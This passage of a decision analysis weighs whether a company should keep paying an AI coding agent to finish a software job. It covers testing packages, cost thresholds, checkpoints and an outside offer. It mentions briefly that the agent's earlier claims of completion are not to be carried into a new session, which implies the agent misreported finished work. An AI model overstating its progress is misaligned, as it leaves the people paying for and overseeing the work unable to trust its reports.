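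On these figures, the company should test the 75 packages and then repair the faulty ones. It can start a new session that receives the sound packages, the failed invoices and a corrected handover file, but not the old claims of completion. Both the expected cost of $4,180 and the cost of about $5,710 implied by the slower progress since day 3 are well below $7,200.

### What would change the decision

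The $150 of tests could change the decision immediately. If fewer than 53 of the 95 packages turn out to be sound, the forecast cost of finishing will exceed $7,200, and the company should stop. The audit's plausible range goes as low as 44.

The decision could also change if the failures share a cause. If the tests show that most of them come from the currency library, the agent should fix that and rerun the tests before the company pays for any other repair. If the cause is an early design decision that the remaining packages also depend on, the company should again compare the cost of restarting with the cost of continuing.

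After spending another $1,000, the company should decide again whether to continue. That money should produce about eight more sound packages at the average cost so far, or about six at the recent rate. If it produces four or fewer, the remaining work would cost more than it is likely to be worth. But even if the true average is six, there is a 29 percent chance of getting four or fewer, so the company should pause and look at the causes before deciding to stop because of one bad result.

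An outside offer could also change the decision. If a programmer made a reliable offer to finish the job from the sound packages for $3,000, the company should accept, even though it has already spent $8,000 on the agent.
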